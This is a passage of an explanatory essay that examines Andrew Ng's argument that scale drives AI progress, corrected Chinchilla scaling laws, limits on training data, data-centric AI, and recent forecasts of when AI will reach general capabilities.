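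Without the correction, extra data looks more useful than a larger model. With the coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues originally printed, the larger model lowers the predicted loss by 0.19 and the extra data lowers it by 0.25. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the error to rounded coefficients and to fitting software that had stopped too early. At the scale of Hoffmann's largest model, the original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team's other two methods gave about 20. The corrected fit also gives about 20.

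That ratio has held up better than the predicted losses. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers have reproduced the result. But in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula predicted the losses of much larger models poorly, and the error grew with the gap in computing power. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a revised formula that extrapolates better in most tests.

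### There is no orbit

The analogy is misleading about what happens when one ingredient runs short, because a model with too little data can still work, though less well than a balanced one. DeepMind's Gopher had a huge engine and too little fuel, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training data. By the corrected formula, limited size added only 0.050 to its predicted loss, while limited data added 0.132. Hoffmann and colleagues used roughly the same computing power to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which lowers the predicted loss from 2.00 to 1.97. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, over seven points more than Gopher, though it also used a better optimiser, which may explain some of the gain.

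In the formula, returns shrink smoothly and there is no threshold. With 20 billion tokens of training data, the first tenfold increase in model size lowers the loss by 0.197, the next by 0.088 and the one after that by 0.040.

Developers have also deliberately trained small models on very large datasets, the equivalent of giving a small engine a lot of fuel. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter. A larger model trained on fewer tokens could reach the same loss with less training compute, but the smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards.

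### Running short of fuel

Ng's remark that engines were overtaking the fuel supply now describes language models well. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold.

Developers can train on the same text several times, but with diminishing returns. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites earlier findings that about four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, and that additional passes stop helping by about 40.

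Kim and colleagues tested the extreme case by limiting themselves to 200 million tokens and repeating them as often as it helped. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. For a tenfold increase from 150 million parameters, Hoffmann's formula would predict a drop of nearly 0.4. The formula assumes that the text is mostly fresh, and it can never predict that a larger model will do worse. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) therefore adds a penalty that grows with repetition and model size. The rocket analogy fits this case better than the formula does, since a bigger engine can make things worse when there is too little fuel.

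Better methods get more out of the same data, though. Weight decay, a standard technique, pulls parameters towards zero so that the model can't memorise its training data as easily. Kim and colleagues made it up to about 30 times stronger than usual, and larger models again did better than smaller ones. They estimated that an infinitely large model trained this way would reach a loss of 3.43, but averaging the outputs of three 300-million-parameter models gave a lower loss. They estimated that their methods combined were as useful as having about five times more data. The experiments were small, and the claim that the benefit persists with much more text is an extrapolation.

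### Fifty pictures

From 2021 Ng campaigned for an approach that sounds like the opposite of scale. His company Landing AI sells visual-inspection software to manufacturers, who have few pictures of defects. Gordon (2021), in *Don’t buy the ‘big data’ hype, says cofounder of Google Brain*, quotes him as saying that nobody has "a million pictures of scratched smartphones". Hou (2021), in *This A.I. entrepreneur is working to bring machine learning to more industries*, reports that Ng had once built a vision system with 350 million images, but when he asked the audience at a manufacturing conference how many images they used, most said about 50 or fewer.

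Ng's answer was data-centric AI, which means keeping the network fixed and systematically improving the data. In *Unbiggen AI*, an IEEE Spectrum interview (Strickland, 2022), he said that the "recipe of scale doesn't work for other industries" outside consumer software, and that 50 well-chosen examples can be enough for a useful defect detector. Much of the work is making labels consistent. If a dataset has only 30 pictures of a defect and inspectors have labelled them inconsistently, software can pick them out for relabelling. With a huge dataset, the usual response is to collect even more data and let the errors average out.

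Taken literally, the analogy implies that a model with only 50 pictures to train on won't get far. Ng did not abandon the analogy, though. In the same interview he said that scaling "still has steam in it" and that, with ten times more processing power, researchers could easily find ten times more video to train on. He had also said in his lecture that a large network has no clear advantage when data is scarce. He limited the range of problems where scaling applies, because a factory can't get more data.

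When Strickland asked, Ng also confirmed that Landing AI often starts with a model pretrained on a much larger collection. The factory's 50 pictures only adapt that model, so most of the data, the fuel in Ng's analogy, was used earlier.

Ng's emphasis on quality amends the analogy, which treats fuel as a quantity. Hoffmann's formula also treats data as a quantity, since D counts tokens regardless of their quality. Hestness and colleagues listed mislabelled examples among the causes of error that scaling cannot remove, so cleaning up labels can lower the floor E, which a bigger network or more data of the same kind cannot do. Deep Speech's added noise was an early example of improving data to address a specific weakness.

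Ng told Strickland that pretraining is "a small piece of the puzzle" and that choosing and labelling the right images matters more. He gave no measurements for this, and his company sells tools for choosing and labelling images. Training the same detector on the same 50 pictures, with and without pretraining, would show how much the large pretraining dataset still contributes.

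## What does the case for scale imply about forecasting AI capabilities?

A curve that relates a model's error to its size has no dates on it. To get from the curve to a forecast such as "AI will be able to do most office work by 2030", a forecaster needs four claims:

1. Larger models trained on more data do better on a measured task.
2. The improvement is predictable, so small experiments show how well a larger model will do.
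3. Lower error on that task brings broad capabilities, including ones nobody trained for directly.
4. Growth in computing power and data determines when those capabilities arrive.

Ng argued that larger models with more data do better. His charts and his rocket analogy concern performance at a given task, such as transcribing speech. The later scaling laws made the improvement fairly predictable, at least for a model's loss. Someone can accept all of this and still expect, as Ng does, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can, is decades away.

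### From lower error to broader ability

A model's abilities can improve suddenly even when its error rate falls steadily. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets 5% of steps wrong will finish the job 0.6% of the time. If it gets 1% wrong, it will finish 37% of the time, and at 0.1% it will finish 90% of the time. Real models can catch some of their mistakes, so these numbers are only illustrative. But a forecaster could predict the error rate accurately and still misjudge when the model will become useful.

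Benchmark scores are also easy to misjudge. In 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) partly blames his not appreciating that, on a steady logarithmic trend, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

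Loss is an incomplete guide to ability. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. In this later stage, the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a reward.

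Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. Comparisons of loss between companies are unreliable because companies measure it on different texts, but each comparison here is between models from the same company.

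Loss can also improve without a matching gain in ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Progress on measures of capability hasn't sped up nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. This fits with reinforcement learning being easiest to apply where software can check the answer.

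### Better methods also set the date

The claim that growth in resources determines when capabilities arrive is the weakest in the argument, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) built a single scale for comparing models that had taken different tests. They then used data on training compute to separate gains due to more compute from those due to better software. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

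Accounting for more efficient methods makes a large difference to a forecast. Suppose some ability would need 1,000 times today's training compute with today's methods. If compute grows fourfold a year, the estimate that Kim and colleagues cite for pretraining, the wait is five years. If methods also become six times more efficient every year, the combined growth is 24-fold and the wait is 2.2 years. If they become only three times more efficient, it is 2.8 years. Ignoring efficiency gains therefore puts the forecast off by more than two years, compared with about seven months for getting the yearly gain wrong by a factor of two.

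Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. He adds that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. If those overestimates have grown over time, studies that rely on them overstate the contribution of scale and understate the gain in efficiency.

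Forecasters also have reason to distrust any single figure for efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, and argues that their agreement is a coincidence because they measure different things. One tracks the cost of running models, and mostly reflects companies training small models to imitate their best ones.

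In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested efficiency directly by training models on combinations of model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models a 3.7-fold gain. Much of what forecasters call "algorithmic" progress may therefore come from better text, which is consistent with Ng's later emphasis on data quality.

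If those two gains multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year. That is far below sixfold, but Patel and Han tested only pretraining with publicly known methods, and their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26.

The size of the training runs matters because many improvements help large models more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a design that saves 10% at 10^20 operations might make training four times as efficient at 10^25. In such cases it makes little sense to divide the gain between the method and the size.

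Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better methods, so total computing power remains useful for forecasting. The size of the largest training run is much less useful, since capabilities can advance even if that size stays the same.

### Forecasting from the length of tasks

Some forecasters extrapolate from what models can do instead of how large they are. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given success rate. On METR's original chart, the horizon of the best models doubled about every four months.

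The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used this measure to predict when AI will reach the "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) write that he did so partly because he had shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to four and lowered the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one.

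A simple calculation shows how much these assumptions matter. According to Todd, models reached a three-hour horizon at 80% success in April 2026. Taking a working year as 2,000 hours, steady doubling from there gives these dates:

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three working years | Spring 2031 | End of 2029 |
| One working year | Summer 2030 | Mid-2029 |

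The same data therefore give dates almost two years apart. Kokotajlo's date is earlier still, partly because his model allows the trend to speed up. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that the method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

By November the group's timelines had become much shorter. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a leading company will probably be better off with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

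Lifland and colleagues' main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

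This forecast depends much less on Ng's case for scale than on AI speeding up its own development. It's also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. He compares an extrapolation of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. A constant ratio of that size would delay a forecast by only about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the delay could be much longer.

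The recent record somewhat supports the faster forecasts. *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. But most other forecasters underestimated progress. Todd finds that the public, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) all expected slower progress than occurred over the previous 18 months.

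### Ng's argument in 2015

Ng didn't expect superintelligence soon and called the hype about it and killer robots overblown, partly because AI still learned in such limited ways. In his Fortune interview with Harris, he said that almost all the economic value of AI came from supervised learning, which maps an input to an output, such as an email to "spam" or "not spam", or a recording to a transcript. He called this "such a narrow form of learning". People learn in many other ways, he said, and researchers hadn't yet found the right ideas for those. He described algorithms that discover things in data without being told what to look for as "incredibly rudimentary".

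Ng expected a better input-output mapping to be very useful without becoming a general intelligence. This was a reasonable description of the systems he was building. Deep Speech, for example, got better at transcription as it grew but never learned to do anything else.

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, took a different lesson from the same lab. He worked with Ng early in his career and was the first author of *Deep Speech 2*. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he recalled that speech networks at Baidu improved as he made them larger and trained them longer on more data. He hadn't measured the effect precisely, and at first he thought it might be specific to speech. The results of OpenAI's GPT-1 language model later persuaded him that the same approach would work for language.

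Amodei's observations at Baidu support only the claim that larger models with more data do better. Neither he nor Ng could have learned from a speech recogniser whether scaling would produce general abilities.

### How language models tested the argument

Language models provided a much better test. They map the text so far to the next token, which is the kind of mapping Ng described, but they learn it through self-supervised learning, in which the answers come from the text itself.

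Predicting the next word is a narrow task, but doing it well requires a very broad range of abilities. Predicting what follows "17 × 23 =" requires arithmetic, and predicting the last page of a detective story may require working out who did it. As the models grew, they learned to translate, summarise, write programs and answer questions without separate training for each task. Ng had treated supervised mappings and learning from unlabelled data as separate problems, but language models solved much of the problem of learning from unlabelled data by learning a supervised mapping from text to the next word.

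In 2015 Ng doubted that a computer could follow a correction like "Please call Carol at 555-1000 … no, wait, 1005". Today's language models handle such corrections easily.

Ng's best reply is that this took more than size. Researchers also needed the transformer, the 2017 network design behind current language models, and new training methods such as reinforcement learning for reasoning. Reinforcement learning is another form of learning, because the model gets a reward for a good result instead of a correct answer to copy. Ng was therefore at least partly right in 2015 that ideas were missing.

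Epoch AI's capability index offers some support. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for models without reasoning training. The gap probably overstates the effect of that training, since the leading labs have put much of their effort into reasoning models. The three Claude Sonnet models are a cleaner comparison, because their scores rose by ten points while their pretraining loss barely changed.

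Even so, Ng underestimated what the mapping could do. Reinforcement learning works as well as it does largely because it starts from a model that next-token prediction has already made broadly capable. The missing ideas also didn't take long to find. The transformer appeared two years after his interview, and reasoning models nine years after. "We don't have the right ideas yet" is a reason not to expect superintelligence immediately, but predicting a long wait also requires an estimate of how long the ideas will take to find, which Ng did not give.

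### Decades away

Ng's forecasts of general AI have changed much less than the technology. In 2015 he gave no date or formal definition. When Harris asked about computers that think like humans, Ng replied that they were "much further off than some people think".

Ten years later his view was similar. After a developer conference in New York in late 2025, MITSMR Middle East's *Andrew Ng Joins Ongoing Row on AGI, Calls it 'Limited'* reported that he saw AGI as a distant possibility.

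He offered a more precise definition in a New Year letter, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). In his "Turing-AGI Test", a judge gives a computer or a skilled professional several days of work on an ordinary machine with internet access. The work might include training for a job, such as answering calls, and then doing it with feedback. The computer passes if it does the work as well as the professional. Later that month, in a Davos interview with India's Economic Times, he dismissed talk of AGI within two quarters as hype and accused companies of making the definition easier to meet.

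In an interview published by Fast Company on 27 February 2026, Ng said AGI was decades away. According to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*, he defined it there as AI that can perform any intellectual task that people can, including learning to drive. In September he told Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings are "much more science fiction than science", but he was talking about the danger of AI and gave no new date for AGI.

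The definitions in the New Year letter and the February interview could lead to very different dates for AGI. A system might do most remote jobs as well as a professional and still fail to learn some things that people learn easily. It would do well on the Turing-AGI Test but would not be AGI by the February definition, because a single persistent weakness is enough to rule it out. Ng used this more demanding definition when he forecast that AGI was decades away.

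AI in late 2026 is far beyond anything Ng described in 2015. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Finding a new proof is hard to describe as the narrow pattern recognition Ng had in mind.

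These results don't meet either of his definitions, and METR's tests of judgment show that important gaps remain. But he has given no calculation for why closing them should take decades. Lifland and colleagues think AI has a substantial chance of being able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Part of the disagreement comes from definitions, since learning to drive isn't white-collar work, but that can hardly explain a difference between one year and several decades.

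The Turing-AGI Test would be a better basis for a forecast than the February definition. Judges could give it to each new model, job by job, and record how quickly the list of failures shrinks.
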